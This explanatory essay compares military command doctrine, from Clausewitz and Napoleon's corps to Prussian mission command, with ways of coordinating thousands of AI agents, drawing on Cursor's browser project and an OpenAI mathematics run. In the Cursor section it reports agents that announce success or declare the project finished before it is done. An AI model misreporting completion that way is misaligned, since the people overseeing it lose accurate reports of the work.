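# Military command doctrine as a model for coordinating very large AI collectives

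## Why large forces lose coherence

Military command doctrine is the set of principles that armed forces use to decide what to do and to get large numbers of people to do it together. Most of it deals with the difficulty of directing a force too large for one person to see or speak to directly. A sergeant with ten soldiers can see them all and shout orders, but a general with ten thousand has to act through other people and rely on reports that are old by the time they arrive. Armies have been writing about this difficulty for two centuries, and they developed their ranks, staffs and standard forms of order in response to it. In 2026 AI developers met a difficulty that looks similar when they set thousands of AI agents (running instances of an AI model, each of which uses tools and works towards a goal) to work on one problem at the same time. How useful the armies' experience is to them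 depends on what makes a large force hard to direct.

### Friction and fog

Two of the terms still in use come from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, he used "friction" for the many small difficulties that make simple actions hard in war. His example is an ordinary journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover his last two stages easily, four or five leagues on the high road with hired horses at each post station. But the next station has no horses, or only bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road gets worse, night falls, and after a great deal of trouble he is glad to reach the following station and a miserable bed. None of these problems is a disaster, and a plan drawn up on a map would leave them all out.

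An army has the same trouble many times over. Clausewitz pointed out that a battalion is made up of individual men, the least important of whom can cause a delay, even though its commander is responsible for carrying out the order and discipline holds the men together. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, heavy ground can leave the cavalry stuck, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general. Danger and physical exertion make these problems so much worse that he thought they might be the greatest causes of friction. A commander with a strong enough will can force the army through, but wears it out in doing so.

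Clausewitz gave no figures here, but a hypothetical example shows the effect of size. Suppose each soldier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a delay on a given day, independently of the others. A battalion of 600 then avoids any delay on about 55% of days (0.999 to the power 600), while a force of 10,000 does so on roughly one day in 22,000. The soldiers in both forces are equally reliable, but the larger force has more people who can cause a delay, so its plans will fail practically every day if they need every part to be on time.

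Fog means uncertainty about one's own forces, the enemy and the situation. Clausewitz wrote in his chapter on the theory of war that commanders plan in a kind of twilight, which, like fog or moonlight, often makes things look larger and stranger than they are. For the traveller, fog is not knowing that the station has no horses, and friction is having to manage without them, which he would have had to do even if he had known.

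When Clausewitz complained about bad information, he mostly meant information about the enemy. *The Nature of Command and Control*, the first chapter of the US Marine Corps's 1996 manual on the subject, adds the surroundings and the commander's own troops, and treats uncertainty as the defining problem of command. Of the three, ignorance of one's own troops grows with the size of the force. Clausewitz observed that a junior officer has few ends and means to consider and can see most of the facts, while the difficulties increase with rank and are greatest for the commander-in-chief. The manual's second chapter, *Command and Control Theory*, explains that all but the lowest commanders get most of their information from other people, and that each person who passes on a report delays it and changes it a little. The reader of a report has also usually lost the eyewitness's sense of how doubtful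 the observation was. Direct knowledge of any particular place therefore tends to decrease with rank.

### Command and control

Armies use "command and control" to mean deciding what a force will do, and directing and correcting it while it acts. Writers disagree about what each word contributes. Roman (1997), in *The Command or Control Dilemma*, an essay by a US Air Force intelligence officer, collected several distinctions. Some writers hold that one commands people and controls things, others that command is an art and control more of a science. The American military dictionary of the time defined command so broadly that it included controlling, which made the second word redundant. But control can also exist without command, since air traffic controllers control aircraft they do not command.

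*The Nature of Command and Control* usefully distinguishes command from control. Command is the exercise of authority, in which a commander decides what needs doing and directs others to do it. Control is feedback, the flow of information back to the commander about the gap between the goal and the current situation, so that the commander can adjust. This use of "control" is slightly odd, since it no longer means something that seniors impose on juniors. But *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US Army's research laboratory, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats command as deciding and ordering, and control as monitoring and influencing.

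The difference between command and control shows when one of them fails. Coakley, in *Command and Control for War and Peace*, asks the reader to imagine directing the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War from a command post where every screen goes blank and every radio falls silent. Units can still follow the plans sent out before the battle. In the Marine manual's terms, the general has commanded but has lost control. Unless those plans gave officers on the spot authority to act for themselves when communications failed, the plans will soon be worthless or harmful, because the battle will have moved on.

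### What size does to communication

Two people who have to keep their work consistent need some channel between them, even if it is only an occasional conversation. In a group of *n* members, each could have a channel to *n* − 1 others. Each channel is shared by two members, so the number of possible channels is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Five people have 10 possible channels, and ten thousand have 49,995,000. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of possible channels, but each member still has the same number of hours for talking.

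No army needs all of those channels, and the formula gives only a ceiling. But members can easily be overloaded well below it. If each of 10,000 members sent the whole force one 50-word message a day, everyone would have half a million words to read daily. The Marine manual recommends broadcasting for general news because it is the fastest way to reach many people, but warns that undisciplined use soon leads to overload.

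The standard remedy is a hierarchy. Every member except the one at the top has one superior, so a force of *n* members has *n* − 1 official channels, or 9,999 in a force of 10,000. The number of levels depends on the span of control, which is the number of subordinates each superior directs. *Command and Control Theory* gives three to seven as a rule of thumb for the workable range. Three subordinate units give a commander more options and combinations than two, but as the number rises, the commander eventually stops considering each unit separately and treats them all as one inflexible mass.

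The Marine rifle squad shows the remedy at its smallest scale. At the start of the Second World War, a squad leader directed eight men himself, and squad leaders often found this too many in combat. The Corps then introduced the fire team, a group of four. A squad could now have thirteen members, but its leader had only three teams to direct. Larger formations use the same kind of grouping at each level, and every commander belongs to two groups, leading one and serving as a subordinate in the other.

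The arithmetic for larger numbers looks like this, if every superior has a full set of subordinates and the levels include the person at the top:

| Members | Possible channels | Channels in a hierarchy | Levels, span of three | Levels, span of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 | 10 | 6 |

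Narrow spans, with few units under each superior, require more levels of command, and a report can be delayed or change in meaning at each level. Flattening the structure removes levels but gives each superior more units to supervise. The manual gives no single correct span. A commander can keep track of fewer units when the situation changes fast, and fewer still when prescribing their methods in detail. Leaving the method to subordinates, which armies call mission command, permits a wider span. Superiors also spend time supervising work that they could have been doing themselves.

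A strict hierarchy also forces messages between branches to take a long route. With six levels, a message between two soldiers at the bottom of different branches would have to climb five steps and come down five more, even if the soldiers were only a few metres apart. The manual therefore calls for information to flow sideways between neighbouring units, and even diagonally, from a platoon to the headquarters of the company next door, while authority still follows the chain of command.

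### Processing more or needing less

A hierarchy reduces the number of communication channels, but it can still become overloaded when too many unexpected things happen at once. The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith built his account of organisations around this problem. In *Organization Design* (1974), he set out to explain why organisations with more uncertain tasks take different forms, starting from Herbert Simon's theory that people can take in and work out only a limited amount. Rules and plans are enough for a predictable task. When something happens that they do not cover, the person who encounters it refers it to a superior, who decides. As tasks become more uncertain, these exceptions increase until superiors cannot keep up.

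Galbraith saw two ways an organisation can respond. It can increase its capacity to process information, by investing in better reporting systems or by letting people at the same level settle matters between themselves, so that fewer exceptions go up the hierarchy. Or it can reduce the information it needs to process. It can do this by making units self-contained, each with everything it needs for its own task, or by allowing slack, such as later deadlines, spare stock or lower targets, so that a deviation no longer disrupts anyone else's plan.

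The military historian Martin van Creveld described the same choice in *Command in War* (1985), in a passage that *Command and Control Theory* quotes at its opening. An organisation that has less information than its task requires can process more, or it can redesign itself and the task to need less. Van Creveld added that "no others are conceivable", and that an organisation which does neither will perform worse. His claim is close to arithmetic, because if the need for information exceeds the supply, an organisation can raise the supply, lower the need or live with the gap. Galbraith was more exact about the last option, counting reduced performance as a form of slack that an organisation gets by default if it chooses nothing else.

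Suppose a general wants two divisions to attack side by side. The general could help them process more information by laying telephone lines, exchanging liaison officers and demanding hourly reports. Alternatively, the general could reduce the information they need by using a river as the boundary between their sectors, giving each division its own guns and supplies, and telling both commanders what the attack is for. The second arrangement still works if a telephone line is cut, but guns on the quieter side of the river cannot easily help the division facing heavier fighting.

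Roman reports Van Creveld's view that centralised control reduces uncertainty at the top and increases it at the bottom, while decentralised control does the reverse. Senior officers design the system, and they naturally prefer to reduce their own uncertainty. Roman was arguing for a less centralised Air Force, and the Marine manual recommends that commanders learn to need less certainty, so neither is a neutral source on which kind of control works better. The manual does acknowledge that detailed command, in which superiors prescribe the method and expect compliance, may suit procedural or technical tasks, an exception that may matter more for AI agents than it did for Marines.

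### Collectives of AI agents

An AI collective is a large number of agents, often copies of one model, that work towards a common goal. Copies share the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. They differ in their context, the text each agent currently has before it, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the messages it has received. An agent knows only what is in its weights and its context. If one copy out of 10,000 discovers that a step in the plan does not work, the other 9,999 will not know until the news reaches their contexts, where it takes up room they could have used for their own work. As with soldiers, adding agents increases the number of possible communication channels between them. One common arrangement is a two-level hierarchy in which a lead agent divides the work and assigns the pieces to workers.

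People expected such collectives to be powerful before the language models that now make them up existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. He expected it to do best on problems that divide easily into parts. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), and the researcher Carl Shulman, in a 2010 paper on brain emulation and superorganisms, considered software copies of human minds. The owners of such software could train one excellent worker and copy it as often as the hardware allowed. Shulman argued that copies with shared values might cooperate more closely than any human group, even accepting their own deletion for the common purpose.

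These arguments are about ability and willingness, but copies that are equally able and want the same thing may still not know what the others are doing. This problem is no longer hypothetical, since collectives of about 10,000 agents have run. OpenAI used one for the mathematical result that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported in September 2026.

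Whether a very large AI collective needs a given military practice depends on whether the practice makes up for a limit that AI agents share or one peculiar to people and to messages carried on horseback. Clausewitz's list of difficulties in war includes both kinds of limit. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, a short chapter of *On War*, he grouped danger, bodily exertion, information and friction under the heading of general friction. An AI agent has no body to endanger or exhaust, but it can have poor information, and a collective can suffer friction because it consists of separate parts, as a battalion does.

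The span of control is one of the harder cases to classify. If the limit of about seven subordinates comes from human attention, a lead agent able to follow a hundred workers would need only three levels to direct 10,000, and a collective would not need most of an army's ranks. But if the limit comes from how much any superior has to read about each subordinate, an agent with a finite context has a limit too, and nobody can find that number in a military manual.

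## Dividing a mass into units that can act alone

The best-known military example of Galbraith's self-contained unit is the army corps of Napoleon's France. Eighteenth-century generals mostly kept an army together as it marched and fought. Wasson (1998), in *Innovator or Imitator*, traces an early move away from this practice to Pierre de Bourcet, who ran a French school for staff officers. Around 1771 Bourcet taught his students to send an army through mountains in several columns on separate roads. Each column had to be strong enough to hold off an attack until its neighbours arrived. Where a side road led to the next column's route, a column had to secure the junction and wait for its neighbour to draw level, so that no enemy could slip between them. Bourcet's columns divided an army only temporarily, but in March 1800 Napoleon made the division permanent.

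### Napoleon's corps

A corps was a small army with every kind of soldier in it. PBS's *About Napoleon* says it usually had two or more infantry divisions of about 12,000 men each, a cavalry brigade of about 2,500, and six to eight artillery companies of 100 to 120 men each. It also had engineers, medical units, a supply train and a headquarters staff. A marshal or senior general usually commanded it. Wasson puts the total at 20,000 to 40,000 men. A division could manoeuvre on a battlefield but not much beyond it, and Riley writes in *Napoleon as a General* that people of the time considered the corps the smallest command able to act independently.

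Each corps also gathered food in its own area, so two corps never competed for the same villages and nobody had to ration a common stock. Some commanders equipped their corps unusually well. HistoryNet quotes a report by Marshal Davout of III Corps that in October 1806 each of his soldiers had two pairs of shoes in his pack and one on his feet.

At the start of a campaign Napoleon spread his corps widely, sometimes over more than 200 miles, which hid his objective and gave each corps its own roads. He drew them closer together as they approached the enemy. In one formation, the battalion square, they marched on parallel roads with one corps in front, others to the left and right, another in reserve and cavalry screening them all. Whichever corps met the enemy engaged it, and the neighbouring corps followed a standing rule to march to the sound of the guns unless ordered otherwise. They could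 arrive on the enemy's flank or rear. Napoleon did not have to know in advance where the enemy was, because the formation could fight in any direction.

Corps had to stay close enough together that news of an attack could reach a neighbour, and the neighbour could arrive, before the attacked corps gave way. Wasson writes that commanders expected a corps to hold off an enemy army for at least a day, and that corps moved within one or two days' march of each other. PBS gives a stricter limit of one day's march, or about 20 miles. If a rider covers 8 miles an hour and a column of infantry 2.5, a corps 20 miles away hears the news after two and a half hours and arrives eight hours later, ten and a half hours in all. At 40 miles the total is 21 hours, with no time for sleep, which leaves almost no margin if the first corps can last only a day. Faster marching could widen the margin. Davout's leading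 division once covered more than 140 kilometres in just over 48 hours to join Napoleon at Austerlitz.

### One corps against an army

Napoleon's campaign against Prussia in October 1806 severely tested the design. History of War's *Battle of Auerstädt, 14 October 1806* traces his guesses day by day. On 10 October he believed that the Prussians were heading east for Gera. The next day he learned that they were not, and concluded that they must be gathering around Erfurt, in the west. On 12 October he turned the army left, planning to attack on the 16th. On the 13th he issued three sets of orders. The first sent Marshal Bernadotte's corps to join Davout's. After new reports he redirected Bernadotte to Dornburg, further south on the river Saale. Then Marshal Lannes reported that he faced a strong force at Jena. Napoleon took this for the main Prussian army, ordered most of his men to Jena, and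 told Davout to come in behind the Prussians by way of Auerstedt.

He was wrong. The force at Jena was a flank guard, and the main Prussian army was retreating along the road Davout was about to take. Davout had about 29,300 men and 46 guns. The Prussians had at least 60,000 men, of whom about 50,000 fought. The two sides ran into each other in fog at about seven in the morning.

Davout's three divisions were strung out along the road, so the corps had to fight much as the whole army did, with the first arrivals holding until the others came up. Gudin's division held the village of Hassenhausen until Friant's joined it on the right, and the two held until Morand's reached the field at about eleven. At noon Davout attacked along the whole line, and by half past four his men were on the heights overlooking Auerstedt. He reported 7,052 killed and wounded, nearly a quarter of the corps. The Prussians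 probably lost 15,000 dead and wounded and another 3,000 prisoners.

Davout's corps had fought for more than nine hours against an army about twice its size, but the Prussians made this easier by sending their troops in piecemeal. Their commander, the Duke of Brunswick, was also mortally wounded while his chief of staff, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, was away visiting one of the divisions. King Frederick William took over and refused to launch another attack, although fourteen of his infantry battalions had not yet fought, because he was convinced that he was facing Napoleon in person. A better-led army might well have destroyed the corps. The corps system gave Napoleon a margin for error, since he could misjudge where the main enemy army was and still have a force in its path that could fight it.

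Bernadotte's corps spent the day marching between the two battles and fought in neither. Davout's orders ended with a postscript saying that if Bernadotte was with him, they could march together, but that Napoleon hoped Bernadotte would be at Dornburg. Davout passed this on early on the 14th, when Bernadotte was close by, but Bernadotte still went to Dornburg. The encyclopedia article *Battle of Jena–Auerstedt* reports his defence that the vague wording left the choice to him, and that he did not believe Davout was facing the main army because Napoleon had placed it at Jena. It adds that his later arrival on the heights of Apolda helped make the Prussians at Jena withdraw. Still, the rule of marching to the guns exempted officers with other orders, and Bernadotte's orders were based on information about the enemy that was already out of date.

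### Marshals in charge of armies

Seven years later the war in Germany had grown too large for Napoleon to supervise in person, so he put several corps at a time under a marshal. The Allies planned to avoid Napoleon and fight his subordinates. History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* explains that they agreed, at Austria's insistence, that whichever of their three armies met Napoleon himself would retreat while the other two advanced. Between 23 and 30 August they beat Marshal Oudinot at Grossbeeren, Marshal Macdonald at the Katzbach and General Vandamme at Kulm. *Napoleon's Gamble in North Germany, 1813* recounts that they routed Marshal Ney at Dennewitz on 6 September. Napoleon himself lost only one battle in that campaign, at Leipzig.

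A common explanation is that Napoleon had kept his methods to himself. Wasson attributes this view to the historians David Chandler and J.F.C. Fuller, but agrees with Robert Epstein, who argues that Napoleon taught his senior commanders through his letters and by example. Keefe, a US Army officer, studied three of the 1813 defeats in *Failure in Independent Tactical Command* and also found the guidance adequate. Napoleon dictated five letters for Oudinot between 11 and 18 August. He told Oudinot where to assemble and, on Keefe's reading, to keep his three corps close enough to support each other, but left the tactics to him. He also told Oudinot to expect about 60,000 poor-quality enemy troops, when there were about 110,000.

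Keefe blames weak staffs and the marshals' inability to move from commanding a corps to commanding an army. Oudinot kept direct command of his own corps while he was also supposed to be directing two others, and he would still have had both jobs even if Napoleon had explained every principle he knew. He travelled with his own corps, out of effective contact with the column on his far right.

The defeats alone make the marshals look worse than they were. The Allies chose to fight them partly because Napoleon was elsewhere. Oudinot set out with 67,000 men against an army of 110,000. Keefe himself notes that Davout, Macdonald and others had done well in independent commands in 1809. The defeats suggest that a commander of several self-contained units needs help that a commander of one does not, but they do not prove that units cannot operate apart without a genius in charge.

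### The general staff

A staff is the group of officers who gather information, plan, write orders and check execution for a commander. According to *The Digital Battle Staff* (Marshall, 2026), an essay by a retired US Army officer, Louis-Alexandre Berthier became chief of staff of the French Army of Italy in 1795 and organised its headquarters into four departments, for movements, secretarial work, accounts and intelligence. When Napoleon took command of that army the following year, its headquarters could already turn his decisions into orders for a force too large for one person to direct.

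Theatrum Belli's *La gloire du 3e corps d’armée de Davout* counts 120 orders that Napoleon dictated in 48 hours in September 1806, an average of one every 24 minutes. He also told Berthier to have the roads from Bamberg to Berlin scouted three weeks before the army marched north from Bamberg.

Berthier's headquarters served Napoleon, whereas the General Staff that the Prussians developed while rebuilding their army after the defeats of 1806 served all of their commanders. Many of its officers had studied at the war school Scharnhorst founded in Berlin in 1810, and they moved between the central staff and posts with the troops. Each senior commander had one of these officers as his chief of staff, as Marshal Blücher had August von Gneisenau in the later campaigns against Napoleon. Common schooling reduces the need for messages, because an officer can guess fairly well how a colleague fifty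 miles away will read the same order. A chief of staff also relieves the commander of Oudinot's double job, because someone who knows the whole plan can keep track of the other columns from headquarters while the general is at the front. Brunswick's army lost this advantage at Auerstedt because Scharnhorst was away from headquarters when it needed him there.

Staffs could even coordinate armies that had no common superior. Radetzky, chief of staff to the Austrian commander Schwarzenberg, worked out the details of the Trachenberg Plan with a Saxon colleague and their Allied counterparts, even though the three armies included troops from several states and their commanders disagreed about how much to risk.

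### Cursor's browser project

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, published two accounts by the engineer Wilson Lin of an attempt to have AI agents build a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* appeared in January 2026, and *Towards self-driving codebases*, the fuller account, followed in February. Together they describe several ways of dividing the work, most of which failed.

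A single agent lost track of the task and kept announcing success. Cursor then tried a group of equals, which used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and post updates. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't take the same task. Agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three (one to three in the later account). Cursor also tried letting agents read the file freely and rejecting a change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This removed some of the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

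So Cursor separated the roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor carried it out by assigning tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had taken a bad approach could not correct it until the next round. Cursor then removed the separate planner. It also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the work itself, create only a few narrow tasks, and declare the project finished too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once, and Keefe says something similar about Oudinot.

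In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When it judges that part of the project can stand alone, it creates a subplanner to take full responsibility for that part, and the subplanner can create subplanners of its own. Each worker takes on individual tasks in its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner one report on what it did, what it found and any concerns. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents. The system reached a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week. Even at that peak rate all week, it would have made about 60 tool calls per commit.

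Cursor also removed the integrator it had originally added, an agent that checked quality and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it and could resolve conflicts themselves. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also caused delays, because one small mistake could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors, which Galbraith would have called slack, and suggested a clean-up before release. In a later run, the agents also split the browser's code into self-contained packages, which cut the time they spent waiting for it to compile and raised throughput several times over.

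None of this was a controlled experiment. Cursor switched from one company's models to another's and rewrote its instructions, which Lin thought mattered more than the models or the software around them. Commits also measure activity more than quality, and Cursor expected imperfections in the browser. The fall in twenty agents' output to that of a few is more persuasive than the final rate, because the logs showed that most of the time was spent waiting for locks.

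### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The collective that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was more than ten times as large. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. They gave different groups different versions of the question, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others tried to prove that it can break down.

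Other groups worked on other famous problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine each group's most useful findings and share them across groups. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents, had received this kind of guidance, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

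The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, a token being a piece of text about three-quarters as long as an English word. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the rates would have been:

| | All agents | Each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in total | 2.7 million | 270 |
| Messages per hour | 30,700 | 3 |
| Output tokens in total | 130 billion | 13 million |
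| Output tokens per second | 410,000 | 41 |

If all the Navier–Stokes agents had run from the start, each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes. The true interval was probably shorter, since many agents joined late. Output per message, about 48,000 tokens, is a more reliable measure because it does not depend on how many agents were running or for how long. These agents mostly worked alone and reported occasionally, but they communicated more for the amount they wrote than agents on the other problems, who wrote about 77,000 tokens per message across the remaining 2.2 million messages and 170 billion tokens.

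OpenAI did not say how many agents received each message, but it is very unlikely that all of them did. Even at 100 tokens a message, each agent would then have had to read 270 million tokens, about twenty times what it wrote. If each message went to one recipient, the agents used at most about 5% of the nearly 50 million channels possible among 10,000 members.

The cost was high by the standards of mathematics. In a blog post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) estimated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that, consistent with the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

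The run looks much like Napoleon's way of approaching an enemy he had not yet located. OpenAI spread its groups over several routes and concentrated them once one group had found something. It could also do things no general can, such as replacing all of its agents with a better-trained version partway through. But people decided to concentrate the groups and pool their findings. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so the run is poor evidence that agents would organise this way on their own.

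### Do the designs converge on an army?

Marshall argues that Cursor, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have all arrived at a lead agent with specialised workers under it, without consulting military doctrine. He compares this to birds and bats evolving wings separately. He thinks armies solved the coordination problem before electricity, and AI developers are now rediscovering their solution.

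If Cursor had discovered this structure independently, that would be good evidence that the structure is the right one, but it is doubtful that it did. Lin writes that Cursor began by trying to copy systems from distributed computing and organisational design, and found that not all of them worked for agents. Cursor therefore drew on human organisations, even if it never consulted military doctrine. Marshall also describes Cursor's system as a strict hierarchy of planner, worker and judge, but the final design had no judge.

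Many organizations besides armies are hierarchical, and Galbraith's explanation of hierarchy applies to an insurance company as well as a regiment. Lin twice compares Cursor's final design to the way some software teams work, which seems a closer match than an army.

A better test is whether the AI designs have features more particular to armies. Cursor's subplanners are nearest to a corps, since each is fully responsible for its own part and can create the workers it needs. OpenAI's staff committed agents to the promising problem as a general commits reserves. Cursor's workers are much less like soldiers under a corps commander. Their narrow view is consistent with Marshall's claim that a soldier does not need to understand the division commander's strategy. But Napoleon's corps commanders knew the common goal and were supposed to help a neighbour in trouble without waiting for an order,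 while a Cursor worker has no information about the wider plan or whether it has neighbours. The arrangement is more like a job board than a chain of command, because even the root planner has no information about which worker has taken a task, or whether any has.

This ignorance is acceptable because no enemy attacks a worker. Napoleon made his corps large and complete because an opposing army could attack one while its neighbours were still a day's march away, and the corps could not get back the men it lost. If a Cursor worker fails, another can pick up the task with a fresh copy of the code, so a worker can be as small as a single task allows.

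## How the Prussian army learned to delegate

Napoleon relied on the independent judgement of a handful of corps commanders. After he beat the Prussians in 1806, they spent most of the nineteenth century trying to develop that judgement in thousands of officers, down to the lieutenants. They developed a practice called Auftragstaktik (roughly "mission tactics"), in which a superior states the purpose and the result he wants, and the subordinate chooses the method. Mission command descends from it. The Prussians took about eighty years to get the practice into their manual, and many of their officers opposed it, though later admirers often write as if an army could adopt it just by printing it in a manual.

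### After Jena

On the day Davout fought at Auerstedt, a Prussian division at Jena came within range of French skirmishers, halted, and formed a line as if on a parade ground. *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, a German officer's thesis (Sonnenberger 2013), begins with the historian Robert Citino's account of this scene. In the same battle, Marshal Ney pushed his corps into the French line without orders. He got his leading troops into trouble, but the corps on either side fought their way up to him. The Prussian army had relied on obedience. Goertemaker (2016) writes in *Deutschland und der Westen* that its strategy was outdated and inflexible, and that its soldiers' discipline gave way to panic.

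In 1807 Scharnhorst took charge of a commission to reorganise the army. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes his reforms. He divided the army into corps and divisions that could carry out separate missions, and helped to create a permanent general staff. An instruction of 1808 introduced special skirmishers, who fought in loose order with more freedom than the rest of the infantry, and let their officers decide how to train them. His school for officers taught critical thinking more than procedure. A royal order that same year opened officer commissions to men of any birth who showed education in peacetime or bravery in war. He and Gneisenau, who continued the work after Scharnhorst died in 1813, developed a way of giving orders that set a clear objective and left subordinates room to make their own decisions.

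These reforms slowed once Napoleon was gone. The infantry regulations of 1847 were about 100 pages longer than those of 1812 and returned to mechanical drill. The king had given his regiments a war game for training officers. The commander of the 24th Infantry Regiment treasured it almost as much as the regimental flag, but his officers stopped playing after one game ended in a drunken brawl.

The second attempt began in 1858, when Prince William became regent. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces the later practice to William's cabinet order of 16 December that year. William warned that superiors who intervened too early kept their subordinates from becoming independent and never outgrew their own previous jobs. He told his generals to fight this habit. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded III Corps, took up the idea enthusiastically. He recorded that a general rebuked a staff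 officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

### Armies too large to direct in battle

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff from 1857, had to direct armies much larger than any Prussia had used before. Frederick the Great never commanded more than about 60,000 men in a single battle. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies assembled 384,000 in three armies.

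Railways made it possible to gather so many men, but a single line could carry only a limited number of troops, so the army had to use several lines and arrive on a broad front. As Schuurman explains, the corps could come together only in the last stage before a battle. Better weapons then forced the troops to spread out again on the battlefield. By the end of the century, rifles had five times the range of those used against Napoleon and fired three times as fast, which made close formations suicidal. The telegraph connected the headquarters, but the General Staff did not use it to manage operations in detail. Corps commanders also used it to coordinate with each other.

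Moltke did not delegate everything. Units were not meant to use their initiative on the rail journey to the frontier, so his staff's timetables fixed each unit's starting point, day and hour of departure, refreshment stops and the place where it would leave the train. In July 1870 the plan needed only the king's signature, and two weeks after mobilisation began about 300,000 men were on the Rhine or beyond it.

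Moltke planned much less for what came afterwards. In an 1871 essay, "On Strategy", he wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty "beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. He argued that a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle, and that commanders must base new decisions on its result (the quotation site WIST reprints the full passage). People usually shorten this to a claim that plans don't survive, but Moltke was limiting how far ahead to plan, and the railway timetables fell well within that limit.

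Moltke's 1869 *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* applied the same reasoning to orders. Commanders were to order only what was absolutely necessary and avoid planning beyond what they could foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders, with each level below adding the detail it needed. Where no order could arrive in time, an officer had to act on his own understanding. Moltke had held this view for at least a decade. *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, by the historian Jörg Muth in The Strategy Bridge, recounts that Moltke was appalled by the amount of paper used for orders in a staff war game in 1858 and told the officers that an order should normally contain only what a subordinate could not work out alone.

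### Königgrätz

On the evening of 2 July 1866, patrols from the Prussian First Army found what they thought was a large part of the Austrian army near Königgrätz in Bohemia. First Army's commander decided to attack in the morning and sent a messenger to the royal headquarters, who had the king and Moltke woken. Moltke concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that First Army could not beat it alone. He planned for First Army to hold the Austrians in front while the Second Army, under Crown Prince Frederick William, attacked their right flank.

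The Crown Prince, whose arrival is the famous part of the battle, was marching on orders. Some of the officers below him acted on their own initiative, but others did not. General von Bonin of I Corps learned of the plan before four in the morning, when the king's aide passed his command post with a letter allowing him to advance before his own superior's orders came. Bonin waited for the orders anyway, and they arrived between 7:15 and 7:45. His vanguard set off at 9:30, at least five and a half hours later than it could have, and reached the battlefield at about 4:30 in the afternoon.

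General Constantin von Alvensleben, commanding the 1st Guards Division, marched towards the guns without waiting for orders. He arrived around noon and relieved the Prussians fighting in the Swiepwald forest, who were close to defeat. He received Prussia's highest decoration for bravery, and the General Staff held him up as a model. Sonnenberger took this case from the General Staff's own selection and mentions that Alvensleben was one of his ancestors, but these possible biases don't easily explain the difference in arrival times. Alvensleben's decision worked because it brought him to where Moltke wanted the Second Army to be.

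### Spicheren and Wörth

Four years later, in the war against France, the same readiness to act spoiled one of Moltke's plans. He wanted the Second Army to meet the French in front while General von Steinmetz's First Army struck their flank. Steinmetz had to give up some of the villages that housed his troops to the Second Army. The villages to the north were full and another corps was on its way to join him, so he moved his whole army towards Saarlouis and Saarbrücken. The move put his troops on roads reserved for the Second Army and directly in front of the French.

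On 6 August, troops of the First Army attacked the heights of Spicheren head-on, and nearby units marched toward the gunfire to help them. They won, but lost more men than the French. The battle also blocked the Second Army's advance, cut its leading units off from its main body, and ruined the plan to surround the French near the border. Every commander who joined in could say he was supporting a comrade, as Alvensleben had done.

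The Crown Prince, who now led the Third Army, fought an unplanned battle at Wörth on the same day. It began when one of his brigade commanders started a fight over a river crossing. The Crown Prince sent orders to do nothing that would bring on a general battle, and the Bavarians on the right obeyed and withdrew. General von Kirchbach, whose V Corps was too heavily engaged to break off safely, kept fighting on his own responsibility, for a time without the Bavarians' help. The Germans won and took more than 9,000 prisoners, but lost 489 officers and 10,000 men. Their cavalry division had stayed in its quarters because headquarters had not intended to fight that day, and it reached the area at nine in the evening, too late to chase the French. Kirchbach may well have been right to go on, but neighbouring commanders can't rely on each other if only one of them follows orders.

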